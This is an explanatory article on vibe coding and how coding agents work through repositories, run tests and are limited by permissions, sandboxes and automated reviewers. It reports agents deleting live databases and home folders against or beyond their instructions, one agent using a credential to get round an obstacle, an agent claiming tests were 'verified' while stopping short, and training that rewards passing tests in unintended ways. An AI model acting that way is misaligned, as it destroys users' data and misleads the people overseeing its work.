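# Repository-level coding agents and vibe coding: the risks of unreviewed code that passes its tests

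## Vibe coding and the software terms it rests on

In vibe coding, a person describes in ordinary language what a program should do, an AI model writes the code, and the person accepts it after reading little or none of it. The practice depends on coding agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to search, edit, run and test a software project's files until they report that the task is done. People usually use these agents through products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

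For example, a physiotherapist wants clients to book appointments online, so she types a one-paragraph description of the site into a coding agent. Over the next half hour, the agent writes about forty files of code and a set of tests for them, runs the tests, fixes what fails and reports that everything passes. She makes one trial booking in her browser, sees it appear in the calendar and puts the site online. Nobody has read the code, and she doesn't know enough about programming to judge it.

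The forty files, together with the record of every change to them, make up the site's *repository*. A week later, the physiotherapist asks for a button that lets clients cancel, and the agent edits six of the files. That set of changes is a *patch*. On a project with several developers, whoever produced the patch would submit it as a *pull request*, a proposal that others can read and comment on. A *maintainer*, who decides what goes into the project, would then *merge* it, or add it to the official copy of the code. The physiotherapist works alone, so she is the maintainer, and the cancel button goes live as soon as the agent finishes it.

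A *functional test* is a program that checks whether the software does what it should on a few chosen inputs. One test in her repository books Tuesday at ten and then checks that the site no longer offers that time. A *security test* checks whether the software blocks a known kind of attack or misuse. It might log in as one client, change a number in the web address to request another client's appointment, and check that the site refuses. If the site instead shows the other client's name and the reason for the visit, it has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. Every functional test in the repository can pass despite this flaw, because booking and cancelling still work.

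### Where the term came from and how it widened

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. The programmer Willison (2025) reprinted the post in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy accepted every change the model proposed and had stopped reading the "diffs", the line-by-line displays of what a patch alters. He pasted error messages back without comment, and when the model could not fix a bug, he asked for random changes until the bug went away. He admitted that the code had grown "beyond my usual comprehension", and he thought all this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The original description therefore came with a limit on its use, and Karpathy was an expert who could have read the code but chose not to. The physiotherapist's site was not a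 throwaway project, and it was not built by someone who could have read the code.

People used the phrase without the limit, and within weeks Willison was complaining that they applied it to any code written with a model's help. He defined it more narrowly, as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to a colleague, Willison calls that software development, even if a model wrote the code.

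Popular usage broadened the term. Collins made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025 after its lexicographers saw a surge in use, according to The Independent's *What does vibe coding mean?* Collins defines it as software development that "turns natural language into computer code using AI", according to The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary*. This definition omits whether anyone looks at the code. By February 2026, Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, was calling it a "suitcase term" that people used both for weekend hacks and for disciplined work in which agents write the code under human oversight. Karpathy had by then named the more structured kind of work "agentic engineering", according to Delve's *Agentic engineering solves the vibe coding problem in workplaces*.

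Researchers also disagree about what "vibe coding" means. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources published up to September 2026 and used two definitions. Under the minimum definition, a person states intent mainly in natural language, and one or more models write and revise the code as the person makes further requests. The stricter definition, which they trace to Karpathy, adds that line-by-line review is reduced or absent and that the person accepts or rejects the output mainly based on how it behaves. They left review out of the minimum definition because their sources disagreed about how much of it the practice involves. A statistic about "vibe coding" may therefore describe code that somebody read carefully, so it is worth checking which definition was used. Of the 146 sources that deal directly with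 the practice, only 58 are empirical studies or tool evaluations, and most of the rest are experience reports and opinion.

### Who decides, and who reads

In AI-assisted programming, a developer uses a model to write code but still designs the software, reads the result and takes responsibility for it. Vibe coding differs in who makes the design decisions and whether anyone reads the code. For the booking site, the agent decided where to store client records, whether viewing an appointment requires a password, and how long to keep old data. The physiotherapist did not know these decisions were being made, so she did not overrule any of them.

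A person can keep a good part of the design without reading any of the code. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one video-maker who advises writing the test cases by hand and then letting the model generate code freely: "if I see those green flags the job is done". This person decides what the software must do by writing the tests, then accepts the code unread once they pass.

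Their study is the closest look so far at what vibe coders do. The researchers analysed 20 YouTube videos, of which 13 were opinion pieces and seven were recordings of people building software. The seven recordings contained about 16 hours of footage and 254 prompts. Four of the seven builders read code or diffs at least some of the time, and three never did. Two of the four who read code also accepted everything the model proposed, so accepting a change is a poor guide to whether the builder had read it.

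The builders varied widely in how closely they checked the model's work. One did not open a single file in nearly five hours and once sent 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages. Close to 40% of that person's prompts repeated an earlier request without adding any information, which the paper's title calls "rolling the dice". Another builder, who was comfortable with code, checked the model's work on 28 of 54 prompts, verified the output on others, and rejected five of the proposed changes. A third asked the model for automated tests and saw them all pass, but distrusted the result, remarking that the model had probably written the tests to pass. That builder then printed values from the running program, thought up more edge cases with the model's help, and found a bug.

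These streamers perform for an audience, and Chou and colleagues point out that some of the recklessness was for show. One streamer announced that he would accept everything "without even reading" because that was what vibe coding meant. The recordings establish that the range exists, but they can't be used to estimate how many people fall at each point on it.

Experienced developers at work seem to be among the more careful users of coding agents, or were in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study that observed 13 of them and surveyed 99, found that they kept control of design and implementation when they used agents and avoided pure vibe coding.

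*From Prompting to Verification*, a later survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), compares 162 self-described vibe coders, split equally between professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it had no programming background. The three groups had similar opinions of the code, and all tended to agree that it sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run. People who cannot check the code therefore appear to be about as aware as professionals that it needs checking.

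How often people check may depend less on job title than on practice. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how people spent their time, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant, and those who regularly wrote code without a model's help checked more often. The data are self-reported and come from a small online panel. Three quarters of the panel used ChatGPT, about a quarter used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and only about 7% used Cursor, so the findings may not apply to people who give an agent a whole repository.

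### Why people do it, and how many

Speed is the motive practitioners most often give when they write about vibe coding. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles and found 140 passages in which someone gave a motive. Of these, 62% were about speed, 14% about access for people who could not otherwise build software, and 11% about learning. Only 3% were about quick prototypes, even though novices and professionals in the 2026 survey gave the prototyping item the highest possible median rating, a point above speed. The method probably explains the gap, because each passage was assigned a single theme, and an account of building a demo in an afternoon could be counted under speed instead of prototyping.

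Of the 132 passages on quality checks in the same review, 36% described skipping the checks, 18% trusting the code outright, 10% leaving the checking to the AI, and 29% testing or editing by hand. These percentages should not be read as shares of users, because Fawzy and colleagues excluded accounts by experienced developers who kept up critical oversight, which skews the collection towards skipped checks.

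Access is the motive on which non-developers and professionals differ. Asked in the 2026 survey whether vibe coding lets them build software they could not have built otherwise, non-developers gave a median answer of five out of five and professionals gave three. Willison, though strict about the term, regards this access as the great promise of vibe coding, because he thinks people should be able to automate a tedious task without a computer science degree. It is much less clear how well vibe coding works for non-developers. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video and concluded that programming expertise is essential to doing it successfully, but acknowledges that it studied only people with some expertise.

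*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence of how common vibe coding is. It covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records whether the agent or a human wrote each line of the saved code. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, which the researchers call vibe coding. In 34% the human and the agent shared the writing, and in 25% the human wrote all of the code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. The share of vibe-coding sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months of data, which run to September.

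That is a steep rise, but it was among early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs. The definition also covers only who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. In vibe-coding sessions, as in the others, users corrected or objected to the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts. But they kept 65% of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 56% in shared sessions, and Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether the agent's output matched what users wanted better or users were checking it less carefully. Users surely read some of the 41% and left some agent-written code in the shared sessions unread. Nobody yet knows how much software goes into use unread.

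In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, which Fawzy and colleagues cite, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 51% of professionals used them every day. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they include a great deal of careful work.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) reported in May 2026 that he had stopped reviewing every line his agents write, even for production software, meaning software that other people rely on. Fourteen months earlier, he had treated review as what separates careful work from vibe coding. He stopped because he now finds the agents reliable. When he asks Claude Code for a routine component with automated tests and documentation, he expects it to be right, and it usually is. He compares this to working in a large company, where people use another team's code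 without reading all of it and look inside when something breaks.

Willison is uneasy about the comparison because an agent, unlike another team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't. He can now produce a repository with a hundred recorded changes and comprehensive tests in half an hour, and from the outside it looks identical to one that somebody worked hard on. He cannot tell the difference by looking, even with his own projects, so he now gives more weight to whether a person has used the software every day for a couple of weeks.

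Willison can draw on 25 years of experience to judge which tasks are routine. He also still holds that vibe coding is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information. The physiotherapist's site holds her clients' names and the reasons for their visits. Her only evidence that it is sound is one trial booking and a set of passing tests that the agent wrote.

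## How a coding agent works through a repository

While the physiotherapist waits for her cancel button, the agent searches her repository, opens some of its files, changes six of them and runs the tests. A language model can do none of this by itself, because it only takes in text and produces text. The *harness*, the program around the model, does the rest. It offers the model a set of tools, carries out the actions the model asks for and returns the results as more text. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses, and each runs some version of this loop:

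```
context = standing instructions + tool descriptions
          + project instructions + the user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if permitted: result = output of the tool
        otherwise:    result = "refused"
        add result to context
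    if context is nearly full:
        replace its older part with a summary
```

The *context* is all the text the model can use when it writes its next reply. A *tool call* is a part of the reply, written in a fixed format, that requests an action such as reading a named file or running a command.

*How the agent loop works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, gives a small example that starts with a request to fix the failing tests for one file. The model first has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It then has the harness read the file and its tests. On the third turn, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply contains no tool call, only a sentence saying it fixed the bug and the tests pass, so the loop ends.

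### What the model can see

The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the harness has to resend the whole context each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this context contains in Codex, OpenAI's harness. It starts with OpenAI's own instructions and descriptions of the available tools, followed by a note on what the agent may touch, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and finally the request. The context only grows from there, because the harness appends every tool call and its output, such as the text of a file, a list of search hits or the error messages from a failed test.

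Each step resends the earlier text, so if each adds 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the fortieth step sends 80,000 tokens and all forty together send about 1.6 million. Real sessions are about this large. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) ran Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 in Claude Code on 200 coding tasks for the security company Endor Labs. The model wrote about 31,000 tokens per task and reread about 1.7 million. Providers keep this affordable by storing the computation for text that has not changed since the last request. Codex therefore adds new text at the end wherever it can and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

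Every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. Near the limit, the harness *compacts* the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the session. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so the user cannot read everything the model keeps.

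Suppose the physiotherapist wrote in her first message that the calendar must never display the reason for a visit. After a compaction, that rule may be gone, and the agent has no way to detect that it is missing. Anthropic's remedy is a file in the repository called CLAUDE.md, where people write the project's rules and conventions. Claude Code includes the file's full text in every request, so compaction does not remove it. Other coding agents use a file called AGENTS.md for the same purpose, and Claude Code can read that too. Claude Code also keeps its own notes on what it has learned, such as the user's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever is less, at the start of each session.

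The model may overlook or misread CLAUDE.md, as it may any other text in its context. For a rule that must hold, Claude Code offers *hooks*, small programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. A hook that runs before each tool call can block every command that touches the client database, even if the model overlooks the rule. But someone has to know that the rule is needed and how to set up the hook, and the physiotherapist knows neither.

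### Finding files, editing them and running tests

Early designers disagreed about how much to let the model decide how to work through a repository. SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton released in 2024, let the model choose every step but gave it commands designed for a language model instead of a programmer's usual tools. Its file viewer showed about a hundred lines at a time, its search returned short lists, and its editor rejected edits that introduced syntax errors.

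Agentless, a system from the University of Illinois released the same year, used a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose them. A program prompted the model to identify the files that looked relevant to a bug, then the functions and lines within them, and then to write many candidate patches. The program ran tests to discard the bad candidates and chose among the rest by vote. On a standard set of real bug reports, Agentless did better than the open-source agents of the time at a low cost, so models then probably gained little from choosing their own steps. Today's harnesses nevertheless follow SWE-agent in letting the model choose every step.

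A repository of thousands of files does not fit into the context, so the agent has to search it. Claude Code has separate tools for finding files by name, searching for text inside files, and opening a file. To add a cancel button, an agent might search for "booking", get a list of a dozen files, open three of them, see that one relies on a function defined elsewhere, and open the file that defines it. A programmer new to a project works in much the same way. But the agent works only from the files it has opened. If its searches miss the file containing the rule about who may see an appointment, it writes the patch without taking that rule into account.

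Agents can be quite thorough in reading a repository before they change it. In the longest of the three sessions that Compagna describes in detail, Fable 5.1 worked on a repair to the compiler for the Vyper programming language. It spent about 90 turns reading before it wrote any code. It opened files 37 times and searched 35 times.

To change a file, the model either names a passage and supplies its replacement or writes out the whole file. The harness can refuse the change, and it returns the refusal as text, like any other result. Claude Code, for example, refuses to overwrite a file that the model has not read. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) describes a case in which this sensible precaution backfired. The task concerned LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, and the new code had to stop users from reaching files outside one folder. The model's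 first draft applied the necessary check everywhere, including in the function that lists files. Claude Code rejected the draft because the model had not yet opened the file. The model then rewrote the code but left the check out of the listing function. The new version still worked, but it did not stop users from listing files outside the folder.

When the same model, Fable 5, did this task in Cursor, it kept the check. Across all 200 tasks, it also produced working patches more often in Cursor than in Claude Code (73% against 60%), and secure patches more often (29% against 19%). Compagna credits the harness with the difference. The harness probably does explain most of it, since most of the gap came from tasks where Claude Code delivered a substantial but weaker patch. However, each combination of model and harness tried each task only once, and Cursor was serving a mix of two variants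 of the model at the time. Either way, a score on such a benchmark measures the model and the harness together.

The agent runs tests with the same command a developer would type, and the harness returns the output. In another of Compagna's tasks, the benchmark had deleted a function of about 300 lines from a library that cleans up web pages. Fable 5.1 rebuilt it one section at a time, running the 34 functional tests and fixing what failed before going on to the next.

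### One task from start to finish

Home Assistant is free software for controlling the lights, locks and heating in a home. It keeps an error log, which can contain sensitive data, and makes the log available at a web address. An old version served the log as a *static file*, so the web server sent it without checking for a login, and anyone on the same network could read it.

Endor Labs uses this flaw as one of its 200 tasks. The agent has to supply missing code that was part of a security fix in the project's history. It is told to follow good security practice, but not that there was ever a flaw. Compagna's account of how Fable 5.1 handled the task covers the loop from beginning to end.

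The agent spent its first 38 turns reading the file that defines Home Assistant's web addresses, the code that checks logins, the code that serves static files, and the existing tests. (Compagna's count of turns must include messages without a tool call, because the agent made only 33 tool calls in the entire session.) At turn 24, after reading the code for static files, the model wrote that "static paths bypass the view auth check", which means that a page served this way skips the login.

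The agent made its first edit at turn 39, serving the log through a *view*, a kind of page that goes through the login check. It ran the tests on its new code, then used a command to set its changes aside temporarily so it could compare the new behavior with the old. It wrote a temporary test for an unusual case, removed it, read through its patch and stopped. The session took 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66.

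The patch passed the security tests, which were hidden from the agent. It used the same idea as the Home Assistant developers' earlier fix, but the code was different, and Compagna found no sign that the agent had looked up that fix.

The agent reached its insight at turn 24 by reading code, before it had changed anything it could test. A functional test that requests the log and checks that it arrives would also pass with the static file. If the agent had not opened the code for static files, it could have reintroduced the old flaw and still passed the test. No other combination of model and harness on the Endor Labs leaderboard had solved this task securely, so the session represents agents at their best.

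Over the 200 tasks, Fable 5.1 averaged about 42 tool calls, 9.5 minutes and $3.40 per task. Its patches worked on 87% of the tasks, and they both worked and were secure on 37%. In Compagna's comparison of models, more activity did not bring better results. Anthropic's Opus 5 averaged 75 tool calls and 14 minutes in the same harness but produced fewer working patches and fewer secure ones.

### How an agent comes to stop

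The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call, and nothing outside the model has to confirm that the job is done. Claude Code then marks the run as a "success", which means that the model finished normally, without hitting an error or a spending limit, whether or not the code works.

A passing test suite often prompts the model to write that last reply, as in Anthropic's example with the three failures. Agents can also stop well short of what the user asked for. In *SCATE* (2026), Gu, Nashid and Mesbah asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to write tests that would exercise as much as possible of one component of a Java library. It reported that it had "generated and verified" the tests. It gave coverage figures only after they asked, saying that the tests ran about 42% of the component's lines and 31% of its branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each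 decision.

Gu and colleagues then built a supervisor, a separate program that measures coverage after each round and determines whether the agent should continue. Adding it raised line coverage by 32.3% over Gemini CLI alone but by only 6.0% over Claude Code alone, so the tendency to stop early varies widely between products. An external check seems to help most when the agent is bad at judging whether it has finished.

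Tests are also used to train the models. AI companies improve their models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A test suite is a convenient scorer for code because it runs in seconds and needs no human judge. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and three of its patches pass. The passing attempts score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.375. One common method subtracts this average from each score. The three passing attempts get a weight of +0.625 and become more likely, while the five failures get −0.375 and become less likely. Over many tasks, the model gets better at making tests pass.

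Training a model with rewards for passing tests mostly makes it better at writing correct code, which is why the method works. But the reward reflects only what the tests check. Two patches for the Home Assistant log, one with a login check and one without, earn the same reward if no test tries to read the log without logging in. The model may also learn to pass tests in unintended ways.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading models depend on this kind of training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it described using test cases to score answers to programming problems. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, OpenAI states that it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, but doesn't specify what earns the reward. Companies can also reward readable code or a good grade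 from another model. To the extent that they do rely on tests, the agent is trained to pass tests, and also uses them for feedback while it works and to decide when to stop. A fault that tests miss can therefore go undetected at all three points.

### Sub-agents and long runs

An agent can hand part of a job to a *sub-agent*, a second run of the loop with its own context. In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally starts with its assignment and the project's instruction files but without the main conversation. It might open fifty files to find out where the booking site stores its data, but it returns only its final answer, so the main agent's context grows by a paragraph instead of fifty files.

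When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it relies on a summary of work it did not see, somewhat like a person who accepts code unread. The sub-agent has only the information the main agent passed on, so an error in the assignment can go uncorrected. Delegation has nevertheless become an ordinary feature. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, came with an "ultra" mode that distributes work among several submodels.

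Sub-agents and compaction together let an agent work for much longer than a single context window would allow. Developers who build on Claude Code's loop can cap a run's turns or spending, but neither is capped by default. Anthropic considers this fine for a well-defined task, but warns that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time and recommends setting a budget for agents in regular use. If the user closes the program, Claude Code can reopen the session with its history.

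OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long runs. It gives this advice because, in simulations of its own staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, although still rarely. The advice is hard to follow because much of the appeal of a long run is not having to watch it.

### What an agent may do without asking

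Harnesses limit an agent in two ways. *Permission rules* determine whether a tool call goes ahead, waits for the user's approval or fails. A *sandbox* limits what a running command can reach. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in the project's folder and run commands there, without network access. It needs approval to do anything else.

Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to the tool Codex uses to run commands. Other tools the user has connected, such as one that accesses a database, have to provide their own protection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks the user before it uses a connected tool in a way that the tool's description marks as destructive. This safeguard depends on the tool's developer having marked destructive actions correctly.

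User approval also works less well than it sounds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at OpenAI and elsewhere get around it. Some users switch to "full access", which removes the sandbox. Others write rules that allow far too much. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command that begins with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. Still others approve requests they do not understand, because they are tired of them or lack the expertise. The physiotherapist would do this from the first request.

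OpenAI uses a second model to approve or deny Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. This reviewer bases its decision on the proposed action, the user's request and how much harm could result. Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and prompted the user.

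An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer approved too readily, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on invented cases. It stopped 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. People who tried to deceive the reviewer sometimes succeeded, and it doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI presents it as a better choice than full access but doesn't guarantee security.

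Claude Code has moved in the same direction. Users can approve every edit and command themselves, approve only commands, let the agent plan without editing, or choose "auto" mode, in which a classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. In recent versions, sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default, so users who have never changed a setting leave most approvals to the classifier.

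These reviewers have to guard against outsiders as well as mistakes, because any text an agent reads, on a web page or in a file, can act as an instruction.

Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so it can restore the files if something goes wrong. It cannot restore a database or undo a change to a live website.

### When agents reached live data

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose service builds and hosts software from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of the business software startup SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to SOFX's *AI coding agent wipes startup's entire database in nine seconds*. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote on X at the time that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

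In a later case, on April 25, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took the nine seconds in SOFX's title to delete the database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* recounts that a single request to the company's hosting service also removed the backups, and customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions, but while trying to get past an obstacle to its task, it used a credential that allowed the deletion.

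When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". The sentence was widely quoted, but a model produces such a confession the same way it produces any other reply, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong. It is more useful to note that both agents had been told not to do damage but still had the access to do it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and the way his company's credentials and hosting were set up.

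A cluster of such reports about GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in July 2026. OpenAI had published a warning on the day it released the model. The system card describes one case from OpenAI's own use, in which a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the work running on them and deleted files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed.

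Within days, three developers reported losses of their own (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost nearly all the files on his Mac and acknowledged that he had been using full access. Joey Kudish said the agent completed his task correctly, then began a clean-up he had not asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete file path to a sub-agent, which started deleting his home folder, where a computer keeps a user's personal files. He recovered the files from backups.

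OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports of deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, said the deletions most commonly happened when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor the automatic reviewer was in place (reposted in Willison, 2026). He explained that the model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A command to delete HOME removes only the temporary folder if the redefinition is in force, but otherwise it removes the user's home folder.

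According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said these deletions should not happen even in full access mode and promised further safeguards and documentation that steers users towards safer modes. The company also called the deletions extremely rare. It has the usage data to know, but outsiders cannot work out a rate from a handful of confirmed reports.

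Sottiaux's explanation does not cover the case of the third developer, Bruno Lemos, who lost the contents of a live database. In a screenshot he posted, the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". An integration test runs several parts of a program together, often including its database, and many such tests begin by emptying the database so that every run starts from the same point. This is harmless on a developer's practice copy. The physiotherapist's tests also make and cancel appointments, and the agent also decided without her whether they do so in a practice copy or in her clients' real calendar.

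## What passing tests show, and what changes when the agent wrote them

A test suite checks a finite sample of a program's required behaviour, using an *oracle* to decide whether each output is right. The oracle is usually an expected value written into the test, but it can also be a second program trusted to give correct answers. When the suite passes, the program has produced the expected outputs for the sampled inputs. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the expected outputs may themselves be wrong.

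Suppose the physiotherapist asks her agent to let clients download exercise sheets. The agent puts the sheets in a folder and writes a function that returns a sheet when it receives the sheet's name, along with two tests:

```python
FOLDER = "/site/sheets"

def read_sheet(name):
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    with open(path) as file:
        return file.read()

def test_returns_the_sheet():
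    assert read_sheet("knee.txt").startswith("Knee exercises")

def test_unknown_sheet_gives_an_error():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_sheet("elbow.txt")
```

The first test requests a sheet that exists and checks the start of its text. The second requests a sheet that does not exist and checks that the function reports an error. Both tests pass, and clients can download their sheets.

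Then someone requests a sheet called `../clients.csv`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function opens `/site/clients.csv` and returns the client list. A name that starts with a slash also gets outside the folder, because Python's `join` then drops the folder from the path. Security specialists call this flaw *path traversal*. The check that Fable 5 left out of LangChain's file-listing function was meant to prevent it.

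The agent could add a functional test for every sheet in the folder, and all the tests would pass because the function serves those sheets correctly. A test exposes the flaw only if it requests a file outside the folder and checks that the function refuses. An honest user wouldn't type such a file name, so it is easy to leave out of the tests.

### What a clean run establishes about other inputs

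If test inputs are chosen at random, their results can be used to estimate how often a program fails on untested inputs. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, then *n* independent random inputs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is close to 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 300 random tests with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

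The bound shrinks so slowly that showing a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion random runs without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software that lives depend on.

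An ordinary test suite does not justify even the 1% figure. The rule applies only if the test inputs are a random sample of those the program will receive in use, but developers and agents choose them by hand. Three hundred tests of `read_sheet` with tidy file names are close to one test repeated 300 times. An agent also edits its code until the tests pass, so a pass is weaker evidence about new inputs than it would be if the code had not been adapted to the tests.

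The rule also fails against attackers, because a failure rate is an average over ordinary use. If only one client request in ten million contained `../` by accident, the site could run for years without a failure and would pass any realistic number of random tests. But an attacker chooses the input and can send the bad request on the first try.

### Coverage and planted faults

Developers have measures of how thorough a suite is. The most common is *line coverage*, the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. Suppose the booking site charges 20 dollars for late cancellation:

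```python
def cancellation_fee(hours_before):
    if hours_before >= 24:
        return 0
    return 20

def test_fee():
    assert cancellation_fee(48) == 0
    assert cancellation_fee(2) == 20
```

The test runs every line, so coverage is 100%. If someone changes `>=` to `>`, the code wrongly charges a client who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead, and the test still passes.

A tool can measure how many such planted faults a suite detects by making small edits to the code, one at a time, and running the suite after each. Each edited version is a *mutant*, and the suite "kills" it if any test fails. The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could run. For example, a tool could make five mutants of the fee function by changing `>=` to `>`, `>=` to `<`, 24 to 25, 0 to 1, and 20 to 21. The test kills the second, fourth and fifth, for a score of 60%. Adding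 a check that cancelling exactly 24 hours ahead is free kills the other two and raises the score to 100%.

Mutation score is a stricter measure than line coverage, since a test can run a line without checking what the line does. But both are calculated from the code that exists, so a missing check lowers neither score. The flaw in `read_sheet` is a missing check, and its two tests already give it 100% line coverage.

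### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail a correct program. The best-documented cases come from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, because people have gone back to examine the benchmarks' tests.

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the main benchmark for coding agents, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report of a real bug or missing feature and the repository as it stood before the fix. Its patch counts as a solution if it passes *hidden tests*, whose source the agent cannot read. The tests came from the projects' own developers, and according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen the problems, with three looking at each one. Epoch, a research group, had estimated that 5–10% of the problems were still faulty. It now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

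The reasons are in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI asked at least six experienced engineers to review each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining faulty problems had other faults.

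One of the narrow cases concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original developer happened to create while fixing the problem, but the description doesn't mention that name. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before any checks run. The wide cases include a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the tests cover all three bugs fixed by the original patch but the description covers only one.

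OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362. But even if all the rest are sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed.

OpenAI's second finding was that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some of the problems, which are public along with their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. So the tests could reject a correct patch, or a model could pass them because it had already seen the answer. Top scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months,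 and it was unclear what the last few points measured. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

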